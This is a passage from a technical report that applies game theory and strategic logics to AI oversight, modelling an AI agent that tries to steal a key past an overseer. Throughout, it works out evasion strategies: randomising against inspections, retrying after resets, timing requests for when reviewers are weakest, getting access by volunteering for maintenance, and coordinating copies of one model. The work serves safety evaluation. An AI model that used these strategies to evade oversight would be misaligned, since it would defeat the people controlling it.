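If the agent tosses a fair coin, p is 1/2 and the formula gives 1/2 for every q, so the agent can guarantee a probability of 1/2. The overseer can hold the agent to 1/2 by also tossing a fair coin, because the formula then gives 1/2 for every p. The value of the game, which is the highest probability that the agent can guarantee or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, is therefore 1/2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that when both players may randomise, every finite one-round game between two opponents has a value that one can guarantee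 and the other can hold them to. The order of the quantifiers then no longer affects the probability that each side can secure.

Flipping a coin helps the agent because it postpones the choice. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that a deterministic strategy settles every move in advance as a function of the history, which the opponent can also see. For any such strategy, there is an opposing one that counters each move. If the agent flips a coin, the overseer may know the agent's probabilities and still not know which door it will choose next. The two choices must be independent, because an overseer that could predict the agent's random numbers would catch the agent every time.

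The same calculation works for more doors. If the overseer can watch m out of n doors and both sides choose at random, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − m/n, and neither side can do better. Watching nine of ten doors reduces the agent's chance to 10 percent.

Much depends on what happens after the overseer catches the agent. Suppose it sends the agent back to the start instead of shutting it down, and both choose again. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time fails k times in a row with probability 2^−k, so it succeeds within k rounds with probability

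1 − 2^−k

The agent has an 87.5 percent chance of getting in within three rounds and about a 99.9 percent chance within ten, and it needs two rounds on average. The overseer cannot lower these chances, because the agent's coin gives it an even chance in every round. Watching more doors delays the agent but doesn't stop it. With nine out of ten doors watched, the agent still has about a 65 percent chance of getting in within ten rounds and about a 99 percent chance within 44.

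In this version of the game, the agent reaches D with probability 1, but ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D is false because ATL requires the strategy to succeed in every run in the graph. The strategy fails in a run where the overseer guesses correctly forever, even though that run has probability zero.

### Sure, almost sure and limit-sure

De Alfaro and colleagues use the same game, with snowballs and windows instead of doors, to separate certainty from probability 1. They define three degrees of winning, which for the agent and D are:

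- **Sure:** the agent has a strategy under which every run reaches D, whatever the overseer does. This is strategic reachability as ATL defines it.
- **Almost sure:** the agent has a strategy under which the probability of reaching D is 1, whatever the overseer does.
- **Limit-sure:** for every ε > 0, the agent has a strategy under which the probability of reaching D is at least 1 − ε, whatever the overseer does.

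A sure win is also almost sure, and an almost-sure win is also limit-sure. In the two-door game with restarts, the win is almost sure but not sure. In turn-based games without chance events, all three kinds of winning are equivalent. In turn-based games with chance events, almost-sure and limit-sure winning are still equivalent, but sure winning can be harder to achieve.

De Alfaro and colleagues use a game called hide-or-run, adapted from earlier work, to separate almost-sure from limit-sure winning. One player hides behind a hill and wants to get home. The other has only one snowball. In each round, the first player hides or runs while the second throws or waits.

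| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player runs | the snowball hits, and the player loses | the player gets home |
| Player hides | the snowball is gone, and the player can walk home | another round begins |

An overseer with a single surprise inspection is in the same position as the thrower. It catches the agent if it inspects while the agent is copying the key, but if it inspects while the agent is doing nothing suspicious, the agent can copy the key afterwards with no risk of another inspection.

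The agent can make its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes by running with the same small probability p in every round. If the overseer never throws, the agent eventually runs and gets home with probability 1. If the overseer throws in round k, the snowball hits only if the agent hid in all k − 1 earlier rounds and runs in round k. This happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, which is never more than p. So the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − p against every overseer strategy.

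However, no single agent strategy succeeds with probability 1 against every overseer strategy. If the agent would never run before the overseer throws, an overseer who never throws keeps it behind the hill forever. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the agent runs with some positive probability r if the overseer has not yet thrown. An overseer who waits until that round to throw hits the agent with probability r, so the agent succeeds with probability at most 1 − r.

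The order of quantifiers matters here too, because for every acceptable risk the agent has a strategy that meets it, but no single strategy meets them all. A smaller risk also means a longer wait. If p is one in a thousand and the overseer never throws, the agent waits a thousand rounds on average.

A deadline shows how slowly the risk falls. Suppose the agent loses if it is still hiding and the snowball is still unthrown after T rounds. The agent then has T + 1 plans, which are to run in one particular round or never to run, and the overseer has T + 1 matching plans for throwing. The agent loses only if the two plans match. If each side picks one of its plans at random with equal probability, the agent succeeds with probability

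1 − 1/(T + 1)

and neither side can improve on this. The agent's guarantee is 90 percent with nine rounds and 99 percent with 99 rounds. In the two-door game with restarts, seven rounds are enough for more than 99 percent.

In the game without a deadline, the overseer has a strategy that keeps the agent's probability of success below 1, whatever the agent does. As long as it still has the snowball, it throws with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The probability that it ever throws is then at most 1/2. An agent that waits for the throw before running will therefore stay behind the hill forever with probability at least 1/2, and an agent that might run earlier risks being hit. Throwing with the same positive probability in every round would not work, because the agent could hide until the snowball was gone. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that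 such a strategy needs unlimited memory in this game, since the probabilities have to depend on how many rounds have passed. The overseer still gains little from it, because an agent that hides for the first ten rounds and runs in the eleventh has a less than one in four thousand chance of being hit.

### Four meanings of "cannot force"

"The agent cannot force D" can therefore mean at least four different things. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest. "Doors" is the two-door game, with either a shutdown or a restart after the overseer catches the agent.

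| Claim | Key example, version 2 | Doors, shutdown | Hide-or-run | Doors, restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent strategy reaches D in every run | true | true | true | true |
| No agent strategy guarantees D with probability 1 | true | true | true | false |
| The agent's guaranteed probability of D stays below some fixed number less than 1 | true | true | false | false |
| The overseer has a strategy that prevents D in every run | true | false | false | false |

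When a model checker reports that ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D is false, this establishes only the claim in the top row. The other three claims follow in a turn-based game without chance events or hidden states, but none of them follows if the agent and the overseer act at the same time. In that case, the agent may still reach D with probability 1.

The two versions of the doors game differ only in whether the overseer shuts the agent down after catching it or lets it try again. EF D is true and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D is false in both, so neither formula distinguishes the two versions. But the agent's chance of reaching D is 1/2 if the overseer shuts it down and 1 if it can keep trying.

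## What if the players have limited information or memory?

So far, every player could see the current state and remember everything that had happened. Real agents and overseers see only part of the situation, and some forget. A player can't follow a plan that depends on a difference it can't see, which limits both what the agent can force and what the overseer can prevent.

### The keypad

Suppose the key lies behind a door with a keypad. An employee has set the code to either 17 or 42, and the agent can't see which. One wrong entry locks the pad for good.

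| | The code is 17 | The code is 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent types 17 | D | pad locks |
| Agent types 42 | pad locks | D |

Each column contains a winning move, so the backward search adds both states to the attractor and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D evaluates to true. But the strategy it finds is "type 17 if the code is 17, and 42 if it is 42", which an agent that doesn't know the code can't follow.

*Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal* compares the remedy to the information sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. An information set contains states that a player cannot tell apart, and a strategy must make the same move in all of them. In a game structure, q ∼ q′ means that the agent cannot distinguish state q from state q′. It must have the same moves available in both, because otherwise the list of moves would reveal the difference. A strategy s is uniform if

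q ∼ q′ implies s(q) = s(q′)

If the agent's strategy may depend on the history, the agent must make the same move after any two histories of equal length that look the same to it at every step.

At the pad, the agent has only two uniform strategies without coin tosses, and each fails for one of the codes, so it cannot force D. The table has the same pattern as the two-door game because a simultaneous move has the same effect as an earlier move that the other player didn't see. As in that game, tossing a coin gives the agent an even chance of reaching D.

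### Trying again

Now suppose the pad never locks and looks the same after a wrong entry as before. An agent with memory types 17 and, if the door stays shut, 42, so it gets in by the second try. A memoryless agent chooses its move only from what it currently sees. Since the pad always looks the same, the agent types the same code every time, and if that code is wrong, it never gets in.

Schobbens's *Alternating-time Logic with Imperfect Recall* (2004) studied a version of ATL in which each agent has a given memory. It distinguishes four variants, which Bulling and Jamroga's *Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus* defines by the strategies each variant permits. A capital I stands for full information and a small i for partial information. A capital R stands for perfect recall of the history and a small r for no recall.

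| Variant | What the agent's move may depend on | Can it force D if one error locks the pad? | Can it force D if the pad never locks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ir | the current state | yes | yes |
| IR | all states so far | yes | yes |
| ir | what it sees now | no | no |
| iR | everything it has seen so far | no | yes |

Recall makes no difference in the first two rows, because an agent that sees the whole state needs no memory to reach a target. In the last two rows, memory can supply information that the agent's current view lacks.

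Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, measures how much memory a strategy needs. He models a strategy as a small machine that reads what the player sees, picks a move and updates its internal state. The keypad needs only two internal states, one for "nothing tried yet" and one for "17 tried". An agent that works through all 10,000 four-digit codes in order needs 10,000 internal states, so 14 bits of memory are enough.

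In Vester's model, the player decides what to store. In other models, it remembers only the last m states, which can be much worse. If the agent passes a note with the code and then takes fifty steps to the door, one stored bit is enough to remember whether the code was 17 or 42, but a record of the last ten states no longer includes the note. A language model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, is like such a record if older text drops out of it. A file where the language model keeps notes is more like Vester's machine, because the language model decides what to store.

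Memory can also be stored outside the agent. *Using Multiple Models of Reality* (Jamroga, 2004) points out that a modeller can include the last n positions in each state, which turns an agent with limited recall into a memoryless one on a larger graph. If the pad displayed the number of failed attempts, a memoryless agent could use that number to choose which code to try next. An evaluator who treats an AI agent as memoryless should therefore check that it has nowhere to store information it can read later.

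Randomness can partly replace memory. A memoryless agent that tosses a coin before each entry gets in with probability 1, as in the two-door game with restarts. But neither randomness nor memory helps much if the pad allows far fewer tries than there are codes. If it locks after three errors and the four-digit code is random, even an agent with perfect memory has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in.

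### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing which one

Uniformity alone doesn't capture what the agent can deliberately do. Jamroga shows this with a card game in which a player may keep a card or trade it for another. When the player holds the Ace, keeping it wins if the opponent has the King and trading it wins if the opponent has the Queen, but the player can't see the opponent's card.

Before the deal, the player has no uniform strategy that is sure to win. But once the dealer has given the opponent the King, the uniform strategy "always keep" wins. So the player seems to gain a winning strategy through the deal without learning which card the opponent has. The same happens at the keypad once the employee has chosen 17, since "always type 17" is uniform and opens the door.

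To resolve this, we need to separate three claims. Let [s]F D mean that strategy s reaches D on every run from the current state, and let K mean that the agent knows what follows, in other words that it is true in every state the agent considers possible. With s ranging over uniform strategies, the claims are:

- ∃s [s]F D: some strategy works, whether or not the agent knows it.
- K ∃s [s]F D: the agent knows that some strategy works.
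- ∃s K [s]F D: there is a particular strategy that the agent knows will work.

At the pad that locks, the first two claims are true and the third is false, because the agent knows that one of two codes opens the door but doesn't know which. Philosophers call the knowledge in the second claim de dicto and the knowledge in the third de re. Jamroga and van der Hoek drew this distinction for ATL with knowledge in *Agents that Know How to Play* (2004). *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) stresses that de dicto knowledge of a strategy does not guarantee that an agent can carry it out.

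Since K means "in every state the agent considers possible", the second and third claims differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". β-effectiveness and α-effectiveness differ in the same way, with the opponent's strategy in place of the hidden state.

*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) lists all three as possible meanings of a single ATL formula, so a claim that an agent with partial information can force D needs to specify which meaning it uses. The third, which is the standard choice, requires one strategy that works from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the real one.

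The first two claims still matter for a safety evaluation, because an agent at the pad needs only the code to force D, and it could find the code in an email or get it from a helper. Jamroga's logic has operators that separate the players who carry out a strategy from those who identify it, so it can describe an insider who knows the code but never touches the pad. A finding that the agent can't force D because it lacks the code holds only as long as the code stays secret.

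A coalition can also fail because its members pick different winning plans. In another of Jamroga's examples, two players each show one side of a coin and win if the sides match. Both know that heads-heads and tails-tails win, and each knows that the other knows it, but they may still fail to match. ATL excludes this problem by assuming that a coalition chooses its strategies together. Jamroga notes that the players don't need to talk during the game if they have agreed beforehand on a ranking of their plans and always take the highest one that wins. Two copies of the same AI model might share such a ranking without agreeing on it beforehand.

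Even agents with perfect recall can also lose their earlier observations when standard ATL evaluates one strategic operator inside another, as Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici observe in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*. In the formula EF ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D, suppose the outer part takes the agent past a note with the code and on to the pad. The inner part is then evaluated as if the agent had never seen the note, so it is false at a pad that locks. The formula can therefore miss a point of no return that the agent has already passed.

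### Why the backward search no longer works

The attractor search picks a move for each state separately, when the state joins the set. Uniformity requires the agent to make the same move in all states it cannot tell apart. An obvious correction is to add a state only if a single move leads into the set from that state and from every state the agent cannot distinguish from it. But Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016) show in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* that this corrected search can both include states it should leave out and leave out states it should include.

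The search can miss strategies. At the pad that never locks, no single entry opens the door for both codes, so the search adds neither state, although an agent with a memory gets in by its second try. The search can even miss strategies that need no memory. Bulling and Jamroga describe a married man drinking in a pub. He knows that if he finishes his drinks and then goes home, he will find his wife there. But by the time he has finished, he will be confused from drinking and will think it possible that she has left him. His plan works from his starting state, but the search rejects the confused state because, if she had left, going home would lead him to an empty house. The search therefore never works back to his starting state.

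The search looks for what Bulling and Jamroga call recomputable plans, which the agent can work out again at every step. An AI agent that restarts between steps without any notes needs such a plan. An agent that keeps its plan in a file can follow the instructions even after forgetting the reasons for them.

The opposite error is less worrying. Suppose the agent can't distinguish holding the real key from holding a worthless copy. The search counts holding the real key as a success because D is true in that state. The standard definition also requires a plan that works from the state where the agent holds the copy. But an agent that has the real key without knowing it is still in the dangerous state. Jamroga and colleagues remove this error for a single agent by starting the search only from states where the agent knows that D is true. For coalitions of two or more, even this version can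 wrongly find that the players have an ability.

*Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) tested the simple search. The search was much faster than an exact check, but its answers did not correlate with the exact ones.

The original search, which assumes full information, is still useful in one direction. Jamroga and colleagues read its result as what a coalition might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". If the agent can't force D even with full information, it can't do so with less. This extends the earlier chain:

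forcing with a uniform strategy ⇒ forcing with full information ⇒ EF D

For a single agent with perfect recall, an exact method also exists. It searches over the sets of states the agent considers possible. At the pad that never locks, the agent starts with the set {17, 42}. If it types 17 and the door stays shut, the set shrinks to {42}, and typing 42 then opens the door. The number of sets can grow exponentially. For coalitions with perfect recall, no algorithm can settle every case.

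### An overseer that cannot tell requests apart

Overseers also have limited information, and an overseer that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones has to treat them alike. This doesn't always weaken it. In version 2 of the key example, the overseer can prevent D without knowing what the agent is planning, because it refuses every request and every offer. But it also refuses honest offers, so if it must both prevent D and get the maintenance done, it may have no uniform policy that achieves both.

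If refusing can also be dangerous, an overseer that sees only part of the state can lose the ability to prevent D. Suppose somebody asks the overseer to replace the lock on the room that holds the key. Replacing it is harmless if the agent has broken the old lock and the new one is sound, but harmful if the old lock is sound and the agent has tampered with the new one.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
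|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves | the key is safe | D |
| Overseer refuses | D | the key is safe |

An overseer that can tell the two cases apart prevents D. If it can't, always approving fails in one case and always refusing fails in the other. The agent can't force D either, because one of the overseer's two answers keeps the key safe whichever lock the agent attacks. The game is therefore not determined, even though the players move in turns, because the overseer can't see what the agent has done.

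The overseer can toss a coin, which limits the agent to an even chance of success, or it can ask for evidence. Jamroga and colleagues give the example of a coercer who wants a voter to choose a particular candidate but can't see the vote. Afterwards the voter may offer proof, such as a photograph of the ballot. The coercer's uniform strategy is to punish the voter unless the proof shows the right vote, so the voter either obeys or is punished. An overseer could likewise approve a new lock only if the request comes with an inspection certificate that the agent can't forge. This prevents D if every harmless request comes with a certificate. If an honest employee forgets to attach one, the overseer refuses the request and the broken lock stays in place.

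### How complicated may the plan be?

A strategy in ATL can be any function from histories to moves, including one that nobody could write down or follow. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano proposed natural strategies as a more realistic alternative. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the player uses the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is always true, so there is always something to do. The agent's plan in version 1 of the key example takes three rules:

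1. If you are on the deployment machine, copy the key.
2. If you are on the backup machine, report a fault.
3. Otherwise, volunteer for maintenance.

The complexity of the list is the total size of its conditions. Each condition here is one symbol long, so the list has complexity 3. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) adds up the complexities of the strategies used by a coalition's members. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩^≤k F D means that the agent can force D with a natural strategy of complexity at most k. In version 1 it is true for k = 3 and false for k = 2, because the agent needs three different moves in three different situations. If the rules may refer to the past, their conditions describe patterns in the history instead of the current state alone.

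*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) makes the idea more realistic by adding noisy perception and having each action use up some of the player's limited resources.

A short plan can take a very long time to carry out. "Try every code in order" forces D at any pad that never locks, but with a twelve-digit code and one entry per second, it could take more than 30,000 years. The formula F D sets no deadline, so an evaluator has to add one.

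Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, object that any fixed bound is arbitrary, since there is no clear reason why a user could manage a ten-symbol recipe for getting coffee from a machine but not an eleven-symbol one. They instead study how fast the computation needed to choose a move grows across a family of games of increasing size, much as cryptographers consider only attackers with limited computing time. Strategies that must run in polynomial time achieve strictly less than strategies that may take exponential time.

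They also prove that having one general strategy that wins every game in the family is different from having a separate winning strategy for each game. An AI agent might have a winning plan for each company network in a collection even if no single feasible method finds the right plan for all of them.

A slow strategy doesn't prove that the task is hard. In one of Dima and Jamroga's examples, Bob gets sugar in his coffee if the machine's current Fibonacci number is odd, and he has the last chance to press a button that moves the machine to the next number. Their program for Bob calculates the current number by a method that takes exponential time. But every third Fibonacci number is even, so Bob only needs to know whether the current number's position in the sequence is divisible by three. A stronger model may find such a shortcut even if a weaker model or the evaluator found only the slow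 method.

### The role and the model that fills it

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D describes a role in the game that any AI model could fill. Even if a winning strategy exists, a particular model may not find it, or may make a mistake while carrying it out.

Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the first of these problems in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*. They gave an open-weight language model, Qwen3-32B, written descriptions of games and asked it for natural strategies within a given complexity bound. A model checker tested each proposal, and the language model could try again after an error. The system gave the right result in 92 percent of 1,411 cases. In 41 cases the checker rejected the proposed strategy. In another 72 the language model produced no valid strategy, although an ordinary ATL check had found that the players could win. Some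 of the 72 may not be real failures, since the ATL check ignores the complexity bound and there might be no winning strategy within it.

The experiment provides little evidence about what an AI agent could do inside a company. The model received a complete map of each game's states and moves, whereas an agent on a real network has to discover the map as it goes. The researchers also used a compressed version of the model that ran on a single graphics card, and a stronger model might have found strategies it missed.

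A safety claim about the role lasts longer than one about the model. In version 2 of the key example, the agent cannot force D, and this remains true if the company installs a more capable model, as long as the graph includes everything the new model can do. In version 1, a company might rely on its current model never thinking of the maintenance plan, but it would have to retest that assumption with every new model.

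## What if the environment is neither an ally nor a perfect opponent?

Existential reachability assumes the overseer makes every choice in the agent's favour, while forcing requires a plan that works against the best possible overseer. Most real overseers are somewhere in between. They follow a routine, make mistakes at some rate, or have goals besides keeping the agent out of D. A model can include any of these facts, and the answer to whether the agent can reach D depends on which ones it includes.

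### An overseer with a known policy

A fixed overseer is one whose policy the modeller already knows, such as a program that approves requests by a set rule. To analyse it, we delete every arrow that its policy never takes. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, call this pruning the game graph. Only the agent then has choices left, so it can force D exactly when there is a path to D, and the plain backward search is enough.

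Suppose the overseer in version 2 of the key example grants open requests at O1 and suspends every volunteer at O2. The pruned graph keeps the arrows from O1 to D and from O2 to S, so the agent gets the key by asking for it. Version 2 has a preventing strategy, but this overseer doesn't use it.

The overseer in version 2 has 12 memoryless policies, because it has two options at O1, three at O2 and two at O3. The agent can reach D against ten of them. It fails only against the two that refuse at O1 and suspend at O2. In version 1 there are eight policies, and the agent can reach D against all of them. Both of the report's main notions fit this pattern in any turn-based game where the players see everything:

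- EF D is true if the agent can reach D against at least one memoryless policy. A shortest run to D never visits a state twice, so some memoryless policy makes all the overseer's moves along it.
- ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D is true if the agent can reach D against every memoryless policy. If the agent cannot force D, at least one such policy prevents it.

Some policies depend on the past. For example, an overseer might suspend an agent only after its second offer of maintenance. The modeller then has to record the number of offers so far in each state before pruning. If the company's rules leave the overseer some discretion, the modeller can delete only the forbidden moves. This leaves a smaller game instead of a plain graph, and the modeller can run the attractor search on it.

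Fixing the overseer's policy makes the analysis specific and easier to compute, but the result applies only while that policy stays the same. The analysis also assumes that the agent knows the policy or guesses it correctly. In version 2, an agent that doesn't know whether the overseer is careless about requests or about offers can't count on testing both, since the wrong opening move may end in a permanent shutdown.

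### An overseer that makes mistakes at a known rate

If the overseer picks its moves with known probabilities, the game becomes a Markov decision process, a model in which one player makes decisions and chance does the rest. The natural question is then how likely the agent is to reach D if it plays as well as possible. Let v(s) be the highest probability of reaching D from state s. Then:

v(D) = 1

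v(s) = the largest v(t) among the next states t, if the agent moves at s

v(s) = Σ P(s → t) · v(t), if the overseer moves at s

As with the attractor, the right answer is the smallest solution, which gives v(S) = 0.

Suppose the overseer in version 2 grants 1 percent of open requests. It suspends 90 percent of volunteers and sends 5 percent to the deployment machine and 5 percent to the backup machine. The agent can force D from either machine, so v(O2) = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. v(O1) is 0.01, so the agent does best to volunteer, and v(A0) = 0.1.

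Now suppose the company finds suspensions too disruptive and replaces them with resets. In version 3, the arrow from O2 to S becomes an arrow from O2 to A0, which returns the agent to its isolated workspace. The agent still can't force D, because a perfect overseer resets it after every offer and refuses every open request. But suppose that the overseer fails to reset the agent with probability 0.1 each time, independently of earlier attempts, and assigns it one of the two machines instead. An agent that keeps volunteering gets the key within k attempts with probability

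1 − 0.9^k

The probability is 10 percent for one attempt and about 52 percent for seven. It first exceeds 90 percent at k = 22. Without a limit on attempts, the probability is 1, because 1 is the only solution to v(A0) = 0.9 · v(A0) + 0.1.

In the two-door game with restarts, the agent's own coin tosses let it succeed with probability 1 against every overseer. In version 3, the agent depends on the overseer's mistakes, so a better overseer slows it down. If the overseer's failure rate drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, the agent needs 230 attempts instead of 22 to have more than a 90 percent chance of success. A limit on attempts is more effective. If the overseer fails 10 percent of the time but the company shuts the agent down after five resets, the agent's chance of success is about 41 percent.

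These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose one reviewer in ten doesn't understand why maintenance offers are dangerous and approves all of them, while the others approve none. If the agent always faces the same reviewer, its chance of approval is 10 percent however often it tries. An overseer that learns also does better than the formula implies. If its failure rate starts at 10 percent and halves after each attempt, the agent's total chance never reaches 19 percent.

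The formula can also overestimate the overseer's reliability. Suppose the overseer misses one offer in 100 by day and one in four at night. An agent that volunteers only at night needs nine attempts to have a more than 90 percent chance that the overseer misses at least one. An average failure rate measured on ordinary requests would hide this, because honest employees don't time their requests for when the overseer is most likely to fail.

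### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Often nobody knows the probabilities of an action's outcomes. Research on automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions for a robot or another agent, can describe repeated attempts without them. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan for actions with several possible outcomes. A weak plan has some chance of success, a strong plan guarantees success, and a strong cyclic plan keeps trying until it succeeds. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) gives the example of a robot that repeatedly tries to pick up an object until it succeeds.

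Fixing the agent's plan leaves a graph in which only the environment has choices, so a CTL formula can define each kind of plan. The strong cyclic formula uses AG, which means "at every state of every run".

| Kind of plan | Condition once the plan is fixed | Exists at A0 in version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | EF D: some run reaches D | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong cyclic | AG EF D: D always remains reachable | yes | no | yes |
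| Strong | AF D: every run reaches D | yes | no | no |

A weak plan exists exactly when D is existentially reachable, and a strong plan exists exactly when the agent can force D. A strong cyclic plan exists in version 3 but not in version 2. In version 3, the agent can always volunteer instead of asking openly. It may return to A0 many times, but it never enters a state from which D is unreachable. In version 2, either opening move could end in S.

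An algorithm for finding the states from which a strong cyclic plan exists starts with the whole graph and deletes every state from which D is unreachable. It then deletes every overseer state with an arrow to a deleted state, since the agent can't safely go there, and every agent state with no arrows left. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. In version 3, this removes S and then O1. The other six states remain, and D is reachable from all of them. In version 2, it removes S, then O1 and O2, and then A0.

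A strong cyclic plan can still fail, because the environment might send the agent around the loop forever. Planners rule this out by assuming that the environment is fair. D'Ippolito and colleagues show that this assumption needs careful wording, because it isn't enough for an action repeated infinitely often to have each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. In their counterexample, an agent wants two coins to both show heads. It flips the first coin, then the second, and picks both up to start again if either shows tails. If the results alternate between heads-tails and tails-heads, each coin lands both ways infinitely often, but the agent never gets two heads.

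They solve this by requiring fairness separately in each state. If the agent flips the second coin infinitely often while the first shows heads, the second coin must land heads on some of those flips. D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that, for plans with one action per state, the strong cyclic plans are exactly those that reach the goal on every run that is fair in this sense.

The main step of the proof assumes that a run never reaches the goal. Because the graph is finite, the run must visit some state infinitely often. Under a strong cyclic plan, there is a path from that state to the goal. Fairness means the run must also visit the next state on the path infinitely often, then the one after that, and so on up to the goal, which contradicts the assumption.

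A fair overseer eventually makes every mistake the graph allows, provided the agent gives it enough opportunities. Suppose two reviewers must both approve an offer. Each approves some offers, but the second always rejects an offer that the first has approved, so the agent never gets through. State-by-state fairness rules out this pair, because it requires the second reviewer to sometimes approve an offer that the first has approved. An evaluator who assumes fairness would therefore underestimate reviewers who reliably compensate for each other.

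If every possible outcome has a fixed positive probability each time, the unfair runs have a total probability of zero, and a strong cyclic plan succeeds with probability 1. Strong cyclic planning therefore answers the almost-sure question without the exact probabilities. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) states that strong cyclic planning and almost-sure reachability are also equivalent when the agent sees only part of the state. Neither problem accounts for how long success takes. A one-in-a-billion chance of success per attempt gives the same answer as one in ten, even though the agent would need more than two billion attempts to have over a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

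### Best-effort strategies

In version 2 the agent has neither a strong plan nor a strong cyclic one, but some of its plans are still clearly better than others. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) study what an agent should do when no plan is certain to work and it has no probabilities to go by. Strategy x dominates strategy y if x succeeds against every overseer strategy that y succeeds against, and strictly dominates it if x also succeeds against at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates.

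*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that has to build an arch out of blocks while a human may move the blocks after each of the robot's actions. The robot has no winning strategy because the human can always take the arch apart. A standard algorithm would report that the task is impossible and return no plan. A best-effort strategy keeps building in case the human helps or makes mistakes for lack of training.

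There is also a definition that looks at one history at a time. Aminof and colleagues give every history one of three values:

- **Winning:** the agent can force the goal from here.
- **Pending:** the agent can't force the goal, but some behaviour of the environment would still let it succeed.
- **Losing:** no continuation reaches the goal.

A strategy is best-effort if it preserves the best available value after every history that can arise under it. It must guarantee success from a winning history and keep success possible from a pending one.

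In version 2, histories that end in A1, A2, O3 or D are winning, those that end in A0, O1 or O2 are pending, and those that end in S are losing. An agent on the backup machine could ask openly for the key, but this would turn a winning history into a pending one, so a best-effort agent reports a fault instead. Likewise, at A1 it copies the key instead of handing the job back.

The two searches from earlier are enough to construct such a strategy. Inside the attractor, the agent follows the forcing strategy. Outside it, the agent follows a path that reaches D if the overseer cooperates. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that this makes the agent's behaviour adaptive, because the agent switches to forcing as soon as the environment's cooperation makes that possible. In version 2, the agent switches when the overseer assigns it either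 machine.

A best-effort strategy always exists, and if the agent can force the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the forcing ones. But there may be several that can't be ranked against each other. At A0 in version 2, asking openly succeeds against an overseer that grants requests and suspends volunteers, while volunteering succeeds against one that refuses requests and assigns machines, so neither strategy dominates the other. This holds even if the overseer is ten times as likely to make the second mistake. In version 3, volunteering forever and asking once are both best-effort, although only volunteering can work with probability 1 when the overseer refuses every open request.

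Assumptions about the overseer can break such ties. If the evaluator knows that the overseer never grants an open request, asking can no longer succeed, and volunteering is the only best-effort opening. Aminof and colleagues warn that an assumption must restrict which environments are considered. Adding it to the agent's goal instead, as "if the assumption holds, the goal is reached", can produce absurd plans.

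Their example is the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, who has to load boxes onto a ship and wants to survive until his friends rescue him. Under the port's rules, his captors will dismantle him if he stops loading while boxes are waiting. But some captors might break this rule and spare him if he loads nothing, yet dismantle him if he starts loading and the ship leaves before he has finished. Against them, loading nothing satisfies the "if" statement because its assumption, that the captors follow the rules, is false. So no plan that starts with loading can dominate idleness, and an idle plan can count as best-effort even though it guarantees his destruction under the actual rules. The correct method excludes the rule-breaking captors before comparing plans.

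*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) extends the idea of using a cooperative environment to agents with several goals weighted by importance. One of its methods adjusts the agent's plan to what the environment has done so far, and always achieves at least as much as a method that only maximises what the agent can guarantee from the start. An evaluator could weight several dangerous states by severity to describe an agent that takes whichever opportunity the overseer leaves open.

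### Overseers with goals of their own

A person who oversees an AI agent usually has other goals as well, such as getting the maintenance done. Rational verification takes the goals of all players into account. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Rational Verification*, define it as checking whether a formula holds in some or all equilibria of a system. The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can get a result it prefers by changing only its own strategy. For a dangerous state, the two questions are:

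- Does D occur in at least one equilibrium?
- Does D occur in every equilibrium?

The tool EVE, described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), can check both.

In version 2, suppose the agent wants the key and the overseer has one of three goals. Each player cares only about whether it achieves its own goal.

| Overseer's goal | D in some Nash equilibrium | D in every Nash equilibrium | D in every subgame-perfect equilibrium |
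|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key from the agent | no | no | no |
| Put the agent on a machine | yes | no | yes |
| Put the agent on a machine and keep the key from it | yes | no | no |

If the overseer has the first goal, D can't occur in equilibrium, because an overseer that lost the key would have done better by using its preventing strategy. This result depends on the overseer's competence as well as its motives. A tired reviewer who wants to protect the key might still hand it over, but the analysis assumes this can't happen.

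An overseer with the second goal wants the maintenance to begin and doesn't care about the key. In one Nash equilibrium, the overseer assigns a machine and the agent then takes the key. In another, the overseer plans to refuse every request and suspend every volunteer, while the agent asks openly and is shut down. The agent can't do better by volunteering, because the overseer would suspend it. The overseer can't do better either, because the agent never volunteers and so the overseer never gets to assign a machine.

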